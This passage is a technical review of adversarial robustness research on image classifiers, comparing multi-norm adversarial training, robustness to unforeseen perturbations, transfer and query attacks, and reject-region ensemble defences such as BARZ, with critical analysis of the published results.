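| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
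|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| l2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| l1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| Average | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Maximum | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Protection in all three norms reduces accuracy relatively little here. RAMP's union accuracy is 3.5 points below the l-infinity specialist's accuracy in its own norm, and its clean accuracy is 2.8 points lower. The l-infinity budget is the hardest of the three to defend against. With the maximum strategy, 45.7% of images are classified correctly under l-infinity attack, and nearly all of these (44.0% of all images) are also classified correctly under the other two attacks.

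The leading methods are hard to tell apart because their ranges overlap. Over five runs, union accuracy varied by ±0.6 points for RAMP, ±0.7 for the maximum strategy and ±0.8 for MSD. Maini and colleagues originally reported a much larger lead for MSD, with 47.0% against 40.6% for the average strategy and 34.9% for the maximum strategy. They also found the older strategies very sensitive to training settings. Since MSD and the maximum strategy performed about equally in the later test, most of that lead probably came from the settings.

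Fine-tuning, which briefly continues the training of a finished network, makes these methods practical for large models. Croce and Hein started with a large network trained against l-infinity attacks, which had 65.6% accuracy under those attacks and 8.1% under l1 attacks. Three epochs of E-AT brought it to 54.3% in l-infinity, 58.3% in l1 and 78.2% in l2, with a union accuracy of 51.2%. Three epochs of l1 training alone raised the original network's l1 accuracy to 70.2% but cut its l-infinity accuracy to 33.9%, so a network can quickly gain margin in one norm while losing it in another. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

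Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the same large CIFAR-10 network and got a union accuracy of 53.3% with RAMP, compared to 51.6% with E-AT. They didn't run the maximum strategy on large networks, but on a ResNet-18, fine-tuning with RAMP beat it by only 0.1 points at one set of budgets and 0.3 points at another.

Their tests with other budgets also show where E-AT's shortcut stops working. When they raised the l2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5, far beyond the 0.61 that the linear rule gives, a network trained from scratch with E-AT had only 25.5% accuracy under l2 attacks, compared with 37.2% for RAMP, which trains on l2 examples.

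More recent work mostly builds on these methods. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights, and claims the best union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets. Both sets differ from the usual one in the table above, one with a smaller l-infinity budget (2/255) and the other with a larger l2 budget (1.5).

Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, because some papers use "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it to mean the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy. Croce and Hein's l-infinity specialist would score 53.9% by that measure, although it can classify at most 48.1% of images correctly under both attacks.

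### Perturbations nobody trained on

The attacker may also choose a type of change that the trainer never considered. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests a model against six attacks. These are l1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and striped Gabor noise. The score for each attack is the model's total accuracy over six strengths, divided by the total for the best networks trained on that attack, times 100.

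They trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with increasing l-infinity budgets. The last column averages the scores on the six unseen attacks:

| l-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | l-infinity score | Unseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
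| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a moderate l-infinity budget tripled the score on unseen attacks. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the l-infinity score by 6.5 points but lowered the unseen-attack score by 4.7. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the network fitting l-infinity changes at the expense of everything else. Training in l2 gave a higher best score on unseen attacks, 50.7.

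The strength of the test attack matters too. One l2 network seemed to resist slight elastic warping but failed when the warping was stronger, so testing only at a small size would have been misleading. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic warping can also transfer poorly to other perturbation types and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them.

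Training on several norms helps with some unseen attacks. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks against eight unseen attacks. The network trained on l-infinity changes classified 2.0% of images correctly under all eight, and the E-AT network, trained on several norms, classified 15.9% correctly. Nearly all the gain came from a few attacks. E-AT raised accuracy from 7.3% to 39.5% against attacks that change only a few pixels, from 21.6% to 37.7% against small patches, and from 5.1% to 38.7% against JPEG changes. It was slightly worse than the l-infinity network against fog, snow, Gabor noise and elastic warping. E-AT trains on l1 changes, which are much like changes to a few pixels or a small patch, so its gains on those two attacks are closer to interpolation than to protection against something new.

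The broadest comparison, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. It divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. The best model, trained on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, scored 67.76 out of 100 averaged over all the attacks. A model trained with TRADES on l2 attacks alone, using a million generated images, came close with 65.44.

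The models did far worse when scored by their worst attack. The highest score was 3.30, so some attack left even that model with at most 3.3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing. This measure is severe because it compares one model with a different specialist for each of the 180 attacks, and the theorem above gives reason to doubt that a single model could match them all. Still, a score of 3.30 leaves much room for improvement. The hardest attacks were those that move pixels around, such as elastic warping, for which a norm of the pixel changes is a poor measure. Dai and colleagues also found that generated training images raised the average score but not the worst-case one.

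*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an l-infinity network and measured, for 21 attacks, how training on one affects robustness to the others. Training on l_p attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change things such as colour or position, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to l_p attacks. The changes over all pairs of attacks added up to a small net loss.

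An attacker can also combine types, for example by using half of the l-infinity budget and half of the l1 budget. This doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the combined change lowers the score by at most the average of what the two full-strength changes would. If neither full-strength change can flip the decision, the mixture can't either. Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same for a CIFAR-10 network, where mixing l-infinity and l1 changes lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l-infinity changes with rotations and shifts was much more damaging, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

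### Do margin methods generalise better?

No study above shows that margin-maximising methods such as MMA and DyART protect against other perturbation types better than fixed-budget adversarial training. Croce and Hein, Jiang and Singh, and Dai and colleagues compare fixed-budget training, multi-norm training and a few methods based on perceptual distance or smoothness, but the methods they describe do not include MMA or DyART.

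The theory gives no reason to expect an advantage from the method alone. MMA and DyART each measure the margin in one chosen norm. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, any method that widens l-infinity margins past 0.04, whether through a fixed budget or an explicit margin, must stop relying on the weak features, and an l1 attacker can then fool the classifier by changing the strong one. Methods that keep pushing the boundary outwards may also lose protection against unseen attacks, since the unseen-attack score in the ImageNet-UA results fell once the l-infinity budget passed 8/255. MMA might reduce this effect because it gives each image its own budget, but that would need testing.

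A margin method can protect against perturbations in several norms if its loss includes those norms. Before E-AT, Croce and Hein developed a penalty that widens the l1 and l-infinity margins together and gives provable guarantees for every l_p norm with p of at least 1. It works only for small networks and fairly small perturbation budgets, which is why they turned to adversarial training for larger ones.

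## Why can a model resist transferred attacks yet fall to query attacks, or the reverse?

When an image's margin is smaller than the budget, its safety depends on how well the attacker searches. Query attackers get feedback from the target and transfer attackers don't, so either search can fail on an image where the other succeeds.

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) produced both outcomes by changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A CIFAR-10 network trained at the usual rate had 0% accuracy under a transfer attack and 26% under a query attack. One trained at a rate a thousand times lower had 48% under the transfer attack and 13% under the query attack. Zimmer and Karame attribute the reversal to the model's smoothness.

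### Smoothness and the smallest perturbation

A model is smooth if the gradient of its loss changes slowly as the input changes. Zimmer and Karame measure smoothness with σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. σ is the strongest upward curvature of the loss in any direction, so a smoother model has a lower σ.

Suppose the classifier makes an error once its loss reaches a threshold t. Let c be the rise in loss needed to get there, and g the gradient at the original image. The smallest l2 perturbation δ that succeeds then satisfies

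c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³ ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ c/(g·u)

where u is the direction of strongest curvature. The inequality comes from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). If c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the lower limit is 0.5 − 0.25σ. A flat loss surface (σ = 0) guarantees a distance of 0.5, a curvature of 1 cuts the guarantee to 0.25, and at 2 nothing is left. The loss gets steeper along the way, so it can reach the threshold sooner.

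*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if a model has a small gradient at an image but high curvature, the gradient can grow quickly nearby. The model is then robust only to tiny changes, which is a form of gradient masking.

Zimmer and Karame use the inequality to argue that smoother models resist query attacks. But ‖δ‖ is the l2 margin, so a larger lower limit helps against every attacker, whatever their access to the model. Curvature appears only in the lower limit, so a rougher model has a weaker guarantee but could still have a wide margin.

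### Smoothness and transfer

For transfer, the argument runs the other way. Attackers usually compute their examples on smooth surrogates, and Zimmer and Karame argue that these examples work less well on a rough target, because its gradients point in different directions. They count a transfer as successful if both models label the original correctly and both mislabel the altered version. For a surrogate F, a target G and an l2 budget ε, the probability of success is at most

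ξ_F / D_F + ξ_G / D_G, with D = ℓ − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²

Each model has its own values of the following, except S:

- ξ is the average loss on unaltered data.
- ℓ is the smallest loss that the model assigns to any wrong label.
- B is a cap on the length of the input gradient.
- S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any input. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

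Zimmer and Karame state that this bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. However, increasing σ_G alone raises the bound, because it shrinks D_G. For example, with ξ_G = 0.1, ℓ = 4, εB = 1 and S = 0.25, raising σ_Gε² from 0.5 to 1 increases the target's part of the bound from 5.9% to 8.3%. Their argument therefore depends on S falling at the same time, but in this example even reducing S to 0 only lowers the figure to 7.7%, still above the original 5.9%.

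Zimmer and Karame compared the gradients of a surrogate model trained at the default learning rate with those of target models trained at many rates, using the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The median cosine similarity fell from around 0.25 at high learning rates to nearly 0 at low ones.

The bound also requires D to be positive, which is doubtful at the budget they tested. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the l-infinity limit, gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74, so the last term of D is about 3σ. If the curvature σ were 10, this term would subtract about 30 from ℓ, and a loss of 30 means that the model gives the wrong label a probability of about one in ten trillion. The evidence for the link between roughness and transfer therefore comes from the experiments.

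### What the learning rate changes

The learning rate affects smoothness because large steps can't settle in a narrow valley of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, a plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηs, so the steps diverge if ηs is above 2. A rate of 0.1 therefore rules out valleys with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.0001 allows curvatures up to 20,000. This limit applies to curvature with respect to the parameters, but Zimmer and Karame found on 100 images that curvature with respect to the input also rises when the learning rate falls.

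The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 15 learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.4, and 1,000 test images attacked with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The transfer attack, Common Weakness, uses ten surrogates with different architectures and searches for points where the loss is high and the surrounding surface is flat, since such points tend to transfer better. The query attack, Square, was limited to 500 queries per image.

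They also tested ensembles, which average the logits of several networks. The table shows a single network and an ensemble of three, each trained on a separate share of the data (accuracy in percent):

| Learning rate | Single: clean | Single: transfer | Single: Square | Ensemble: clean | Ensemble: transfer | Ensemble: Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 | 75 | 62 | 20 |
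| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 | 90 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 2 | 44 |

Zimmer and Karame claim that lower learning rates improve robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%, and that higher ones improve robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Both figures are percentage-point gains for the ensemble in the table, whose accuracy rises from 2% to 66% under transferred attacks and from 20% to 48% under Square, a query attack.

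Both gains are differences between opposite ends of the range. Starting from the default rate, the ensemble can still gain 59 points against transfer attacks, but it loses 9 points of clean accuracy and 16 points under Square. It can't improve against Square, because the default rate already gives the best result there.

The pattern is weaker on ImageNet. At the default rate, the network had 69% clean accuracy, 11% under transfer and 34% under Square. At 0.002, accuracy under transfer rose 10 points to 21%, but clean accuracy fell 13 points to 56% and accuracy under Square fell 11 points to 23%.

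The trade-off looks less strict in other settings. When Zimmer and Karame cut the single network's weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004, its accuracy under transferred attacks rose from 0% to 41%, while accuracy under the Square attack fell only from 28% to 26%. The neighbouring weight decays gave 27% and 18% under transferred attacks, so the 41% may be partly due to chance.

### Tuning for both attacks

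Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that resist both attacks. They used a genetic algorithm, which recombines the best settings found so far, to try 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next) and batch size. They looked for high clean accuracy and high robustness to whichever attack did more damage.

In the table, the figure before each arrow is the average over all the settings from the earlier experiments, and the figure after it is the tuned result (in percent):

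| Model | Clean | Transfer | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92 → 87 | 8 → 51 | 28 → 30 |
| Seven networks, all data | 94 → 90 | 7 → 47 | 42 → 46 |
| Five networks, data split evenly | 86 → 87 | 43 → 62 | 39 → 44 |
| Three networks, data split unevenly | 86 → 90 | 32 → 51 | 37 → 47 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Tuning helps a lot against transferred attacks, but the gains against Square are only 2 to 10 points. Most of those gains could be noise, since the default single network's accuracy under Square was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% in four of the paper's experiments, a range of 8 points with identical settings. Picking the best of 100 trials also tends to favour lucky results.

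JPEG compression can remove part of a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. With it, a single network had 85% clean accuracy, 35% accuracy under transfer attacks and 30% under Square, a query attack. Tuning does better against transfer attacks on the single network, but on the two ensembles with split data, JPEG was 1 to 5 points ahead of tuning on transfer and 2 to 7 points behind on Square.

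Adversarial training beats every tuned model on both attacks, by 21 points on average, and its clean accuracy is only 1 to 4 points lower. Zimmer and Karame claim in their introduction that their approach is more robust than adversarial training, but their results support only the claim that it takes less computation. The tuned models trained for 41 epochs on average, instead of the 186 needed at the default settings, whereas adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model.

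### Are the margins wide?

In the learning-rate experiment, neither kind of resistance came from wide margins. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the single network classified 48% of the images correctly under the transfer attack but only 13% under Square. So for at least 35% of the images, Square found an adversarial example within 8/255 that the transfer attack had missed.

At the default rate, by contrast, the ensemble of three kept 48% accuracy under Square but only 7% under transfer, so at least 41 of every 100 images had an adversarial example nearby that Square didn't find in 500 queries. Square would probably have found many of them with its default limit, which is 20 times higher.

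True robust accuracy can't be higher than the lower of the two scores. Across all learning rates, that score is at most 21% for the single network and 35% for the ensemble of three. These are loose upper limits because Zimmer and Karame didn't run a white-box attack on these networks. The ordinary ResNet-18 in Al-Najjar and colleagues' experiments had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. A smoother network may have a wider margin than a rough one, perhaps 2/255 instead of 1/255, which could slow Square down without protecting the image at 8/255.

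The adversarially trained model's nearly equal scores of 69% and 68% are what wide margins should produce, although two weak attacks can also agree.

### Black-box attacks on robust models

A larger study supports the same reading for adversarially trained models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) first ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Nine attacks rely on transfer alone, two (Square and SignFlip) use only queries, and two (BASES and TREMBA) combine queries with surrogates. BASES attacks a group of surrogates together and uses the target's answers to adjust each one's weight.

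BASES succeeded on 81% of images against the undefended network and 2.8% against the adversarially trained one. TREMBA succeeded on 90% and 3.6%. Square was the best black-box attack on the adversarially trained network, succeeding on 16% of images. AutoAttack, which can use the target's gradients, succeeded on 44%, so even Square failed on most of the images that could be attacked successfully.

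Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine defended models from RobustBench (eight, according to their abstract). The table gives attack success rates in percent for six of them. MI-FGSM is a transfer attack that adds momentum to repeated gradient steps. All the surrogates here had ordinary training.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square | BASES | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
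| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Swin-B | 27.1 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Models that resist AutoAttack better also resist Square better, and Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. The transfer results support this less clearly, because MI-FGSM does equally badly against ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2, although AutoAttack's success rate is 8 percentage points lower against WideResNet-50-2.

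One model, which combines a robust network with an ordinarily trained one, breaks the pattern. It ranks second of the nine under AutoAttack, with 58.5% robust accuracy, but MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.0% of its images, more than on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has only 35.0% robust accuracy. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network resembles the attacker's surrogates. The success rates are small, but the ranking suggests that strong white-box robustness doesn't guarantee equally strong robustness to transferred attacks.

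### Matching the surrogate to the target

The low transfer rates against robust models also depend on the attacker's choice of surrogate. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. The table shows success rates in percent for BASES and for GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections to imitate many networks:

| Attack and target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
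|---|---|---|
| GHOST on undefended ResNet-50 | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| GHOST on robust Swin-L | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| BASES on undefended ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 17.9 |
| BASES on robust Swin-L | 1.3 | 12.6 |

On average, ordinary surrogates did 35 points better than robust surrogates against the undefended network, while robust surrogates did about 6 points better than ordinary ones against the robust networks. With robust surrogates, BASES overtook Square on Swin-L (12.6% against 8.7%) but reached only about half of AutoAttack's 26%.

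Part of that gain may come from the surrogates' similarity to the target as well as their robustness. The robust group used for BASES included Swin-B, a smaller model with the same design as the target, and the same researchers had defended both in the same way. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was built might have no surrogate that similar. GHOST used a single robust surrogate with a very different architecture and still gained 7.6 points on Swin-L.

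The surrogate also has to stay robust while the attacker modifies it. LGV, another transfer attack, trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects versions along the way. It gained little from starting with a robust surrogate, and Djilani and colleagues found that all ten collected versions had lost their robustness entirely. The ten variants that GHOST produced from the same surrogate averaged 51.5% robust accuracy.

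Gradient similarity is a possible explanation. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

According to Zimmer and Karame, smooth targets are easy to attack by transfer. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* reports that adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss, which should make adversarially trained models easy targets. Yet in Zimmer and Karame's comparison, the adversarially trained model resisted transfer better than any tuned one. This is probably because its margin is wider than the attack budget on many images, and on the rest its gradients don't match those of ordinary surrogates. A better surrogate overcomes only the gradient mismatch. On Swin-L, it let attacks succeed on at least 11 more images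 in every 100.

Smoothness may therefore predict transfer only between models trained in broadly the same way. Between models trained differently, transfer depends on whether the target's gradients resemble the surrogate's. A target's gradients can differ from those of an ordinary surrogate because the target is rougher or because it was adversarially trained.

Zimmer and Karame's rough networks have mostly the second kind of protection, and they didn't try to remove it in their experiments. All ten surrogates had default training, while the targets' learning rates went as low as 0.0001. An attacker could train surrogates at low rates too. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that matching the target's training can matter a great deal, since the only surrogate that was much use against their robust network was a copy trained the same way.

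A surrogate trained at the target's learning rate might not help the attacker much against rough networks, though, because two networks trained separately at a rate of 0.0001 might have gradients that disagree with each other as much as with a default network's. Zimmer and Karame kept the surrogate's learning rate at 0.1 in all their similarity measurements, so they didn't test this. Even if rough networks did resist attacks from matched surrogates, Square would still find adversarial examples for most of the images.

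## What happens when the space between classes is turned into a reject region?

An ordinary classifier labels every input, so wherever two classes meet, a tiny change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some defences put a gap between the classes and refuse to label any input that falls in it. An attacker who pushes a picture of a cat out of the cat region gets a refusal, and has to push it across the whole gap to get the answer "dog".

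A reject region gives every image two distances instead of one. Suppose the classifier's answer for a cat image changes from "cat" to "refuse" when an attacker moves the image by 3/255, and from "refuse" to "dog" at 9/255. The margin is 3/255, the distance at which the classifier stops giving the correct answer, and the distance to a wrong label is 9/255. An attacker limited to 8/255 can stop the operator from getting an answer but can't cause a wrong one. A reject region is meant to increase the distance to a wrong label, but it often shrinks the margin because it includes some inputs the classifier used to label correctly.

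The idea predates the defences below. In *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, Roos (2020) proposed adding a "null" class so that the real classes take up less of the input space. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Barton, Jatho and Berzins (2021) similarly hypothesised that a network would be more robust if the nearly empty regions between data-crowded regions of its internal representation became a "barrier class".

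### Building the region from disagreement

One way to create a reject region is to run several networks and refuse to label an image whenever they disagree. In *Besting the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues call this region a barrier zone and their defence BARZ. In BARZ-8, each of eight networks applies its own secret transformation to the image before classifying it. The defence gives a label only if all eight agree.

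For CIFAR-10, each network first adds a fixed pattern to the image, which shifts about 35% of the pixels by random amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. It then resizes the image from 32 by 32 pixels to a size specific to that network, between 32 and 104 pixels across. Each network trains on images transformed this way, without any adversarial examples.

Write ψ_j for the transformation of network j and C_j for its classifier. To get a wrong label ŷ, the attacker needs a single perturbation η for which

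C_j(ψ_j(x + η)) = ŷ for every j

Under a majority vote, five of the eight networks would always be enough to decide the label. Mahmood and colleagues argue that the secret transformations make unanimity hard to reach because each network receives a differently transformed version of η.

On CIFAR-10, this argument applies only to the resizing. The first step generally has the form Ax + b, where A is a random matrix and b is a random pattern, but Mahmood and colleagues left A out here because fully random matrices reduced accuracy too much. Adding b doesn't change the perturbation η, since (x + η) + b = (x + b) + η, so the pattern can help only by leading the networks to learn different boundaries.

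Along any line away from an image, the reject region starts where any network's prediction first changes and can't end until every network's prediction has changed. Adding a network can only move the start closer or the end further away. More networks therefore protect better against wrong labels but lower clean accuracy, which was 92.78% for one undefended network, 85.07% for BARZ-2, 81.06% for BARZ-4 and 75.65% for BARZ-8.

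The networks still agree far more than they would if their errors were independent. A single network with a secret transformation had 90.9% clean accuracy in the same study. If eight such networks made errors independently, all eight would be right on only 47% of images. Their similarity keeps clean accuracy up but also keeps the barrier narrow, because a perturbation that fools one network is more likely to fool the others.

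### A score for cost and protection together

A defence that refuses often can look very robust, so Mahmood and colleagues combine protection and cost in one number:

δ = p − p_d · (1 − α)

Here p is the clean accuracy of an undefended network and p_d is the clean accuracy of the defence. Of the images that the defence labels correctly before the attack, the attack success rate, α, is the share that the attacker gets it to mislabel. A refusal counts as a failed attack.

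On CIFAR-10, for example, the undefended network has p = 0.9278, so it labels 9,278 of 10,000 test images correctly when nobody attacks. BARZ-8 has p_d = 0.7565, and the most successful attack using a substitute trained on its answers has α = 0.074. So p_d · (1 − α) is 0.7005 and δ is 0.2273, where a smaller δ is better. Under that attack, BARZ-8 correctly labels or refuses 7,005 of the 7,565 images it would otherwise get right, which is 2,273 fewer than the undefended network labels correctly without an attack.

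Under the formula, δ gets worse when the defence refuses an unaltered image, because p_d falls, and improves when it refuses an altered one, because α falls. A classifier that could recognise and refuse any image with even one changed pixel would have an α of zero and an excellent δ, but an attacker could make it useless by changing one pixel in every image. Mahmood and colleagues mention attacks meant to cause refusals but leave them to future work.

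The published scores also don't separate correct answers from refusals, so readers can't tell how many of the 7,005 images still got the right label. An adversarially trained model can't refuse, so every image counted as a success under attack has a correct label.

### The attacks

Mahmood and colleagues tested 14 black-box attacks, most of them with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Two are decision-based query attacks, HopSkipJump and RayS, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. Six are pure transfer attacks, for which the attacker knows the training data but never queries the defence. The other six use the "mixed" method, which combines queries and transfer:

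1. The attacker takes all 50,000 training images, asks the defence to label them and trains a substitute network on its answers.
2. The attacker shifts each value of these images by 0.1, up or down according to the substitute's gradients, asks for labels again and retrains the substitute on the larger set. On CIFAR-10 the attacker does this for four rounds, which takes hundreds of thousands of queries.
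3. The attacker runs white-box attacks on the substitute and submits the results to the defence.

An older version of this attack started from a small fraction of the training data and used only FGSM. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, using all the training data raised the attack's success rate from 24.7% to 66.6%. Replacing FGSM with MIM (also called MI-FGSM) raised it to 74.1%.

Mahmood and colleagues left out score-based attacks such as Square. They argue that a defence can block these attacks by masking its scores and still be insecure, and that attackers who see only labels are more realistic.

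### Results

The table shows the percentage of initially correct CIFAR-10 images that each defence labelled correctly or refused under the strongest attack of each kind. "Threshold" is a single ordinary network that refuses when its top probability is below 99%. "Two designs" uses two networks with different architectures and no transformations, and refuses when they disagree. MulDef-8 picks one of its networks at random for each query, and Xie applies a random transformation to each input.

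| Defence | Clean accuracy | Pure transfer | Mixed | Decision-based queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.78 | 38.4 | 25.9 | 0 |
| Threshold | 78.79 | 83.1 | 89.2 | 0 |
| Two designs | 85.28 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 0 |
| BARZ-2 | 85.07 | 69.9 | 75.2 | 0 |
| BARZ-4 | 81.06 | 83.5 | 88.3 | 16 |
| BARZ-8 | 75.65 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 39 |
| BARZ-8R6 | 77.67 | 86.5 | 89.8 | 87 |
| MulDef-8 | 85.56 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 74 |
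| Xie | 70.64 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 84 |
| Adversarial training | 75.24 | 53.4 | 76.7 | 52 |

BARZ-8 resists both pure transfer and mixed attacks well. The paper's main results give it 92.8% under pure transfer (δ = 0.2258), but they leave out MIM, the strongest of the six attacks, which lowers the score to 89.2% and raises δ to 0.2530. The 92.6% under mixed attacks is also too high. An attacker with mixed access can always ignore the queries and run the pure transfer attack, so 89.2% is a better estimate for both.

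The secret transformations add moderate protection. BARZ-2 has almost the same clean accuracy as the pair of different designs, but it is 5 points better under pure transfer attacks and 12 points better under mixed attacks.

A single network with a 99% threshold takes much less compute than BARZ-8 and does nearly as well against transfer attacks. Under mixed attacks its δ is 0.2250, slightly better than BARZ-8's 0.2273. Of the two query attacks, RayS failed on every image and HopSkipJump succeeded on every image. A researcher who tested only RayS would have wrongly concluded that the threshold stops query attacks.

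### Comparison with adversarial training

BARZ-8 and the adversarially trained network are easy to compare because their clean accuracy is nearly the same. BARZ-8 is 16 points better under mixed attacks, but adversarial training is 13 points better under decision-based queries (δ of 0.5366 against 0.6328). The wider barrier therefore didn't help against every kind of access, even with refusals counted in its favour.

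The pure transfer column probably understates how well adversarial training works. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes very small changes that rarely transfer. Under pure transfer, it left the undefended network with 92.3% and the adversarially trained one with 69.4%, both a little below their clean accuracies. In the mixed test, it left both with about 99%. The most likely explanation is that the pure transfer test counted images that the defences got wrong even without an attack as successful attacks. Dividing by clean accuracy would raise adversarial training from 53.4% to about 71%. The score for BARZ would change much less, because BARZ refuses most of the images it can't label.

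The adversarially trained baseline is also weak. Its clean accuracy is about 10 points below that of Al-Najjar and colleagues' ResNet-18, and Mahmood and colleagues used the same modest architecture for every CIFAR-10 defence where they could. Xu and colleagues' larger adversarially trained network labelled 32.9% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack at 12/255, while BARZ-8 labelled correctly or refused 29.5% at about 13/255. These results are similar, but AutoAttack can use the network's gradients, whereas HopSkipJump, the attack used on BARZ-8, uses only predicted labels.

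### Is it the barrier or the randomness that stops queries?

BARZ-8R6 is a randomised version of BARZ-8. For each query it picks six of the eight networks at random and refuses unless those six agree. It scores 87% against query attacks, compared with 39% for BARZ-8, and its δ is 0.2521 instead of 0.6328.

A wider barrier can't explain this improvement. If all eight networks give an altered image the same wrong label, any six of them do too. HopSkipJump found such images for 61% of the images that BARZ-8 labels correctly, or about 46 of every 100 test images. Assuming both versions use the same eight networks, each of these altered images would fool BARZ-8R6 every time. An attacker who had them could hold BARZ-8R6 to about 41%, so the published 87% is mostly due to the query attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

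Randomness makes HopSkipJump's comparisons of nearby inputs unreliable, because the same input can be labelled "cat" on one query and rejected on the next. MulDef-8 and Xie, which are randomised but have no reject region, score 74% and 84% against query attacks but 40% and 26% against mixed attacks. So on CIFAR-10, disagreement between networks gave most of the protection against transfer attacks, and randomness gave most of it against query attacks.

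The results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, suggest the opposite. Under query attacks, BARZ-8 kept 89% without any randomness, BARZ-8R6 kept 92%, and adversarial training kept 96%. The barrier may have held up better because the transformations on Fashion-MNIST use random matrices, which do change the perturbation that each network receives. The images are also simpler, and Mahmood and colleagues didn't test which of the two matters.

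Small differences in the query results mean little. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that each attack used about 100 images. If so, chance alone could move the 87% by 6 or 7 points in either direction.

### What refusals cost the operator

BARZ-8 loses 17 points of clean accuracy, and BARZ-8R6 loses 15. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs come from attackers, which δ doesn't measure. δ compares an undefended network that is never attacked with a defended one that is attacked on every input.

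Suppose a share a of all inputs comes from attackers who use decision-based queries. The attack always succeeds against the undefended network, so that network is right on (1 − a) · 92.8% of inputs. BARZ-8R6 is right on (1 − a) · 77.7% and labels correctly or refuses another a · 67.6%. The two totals are equal when a is about 18%, and below that share the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall.

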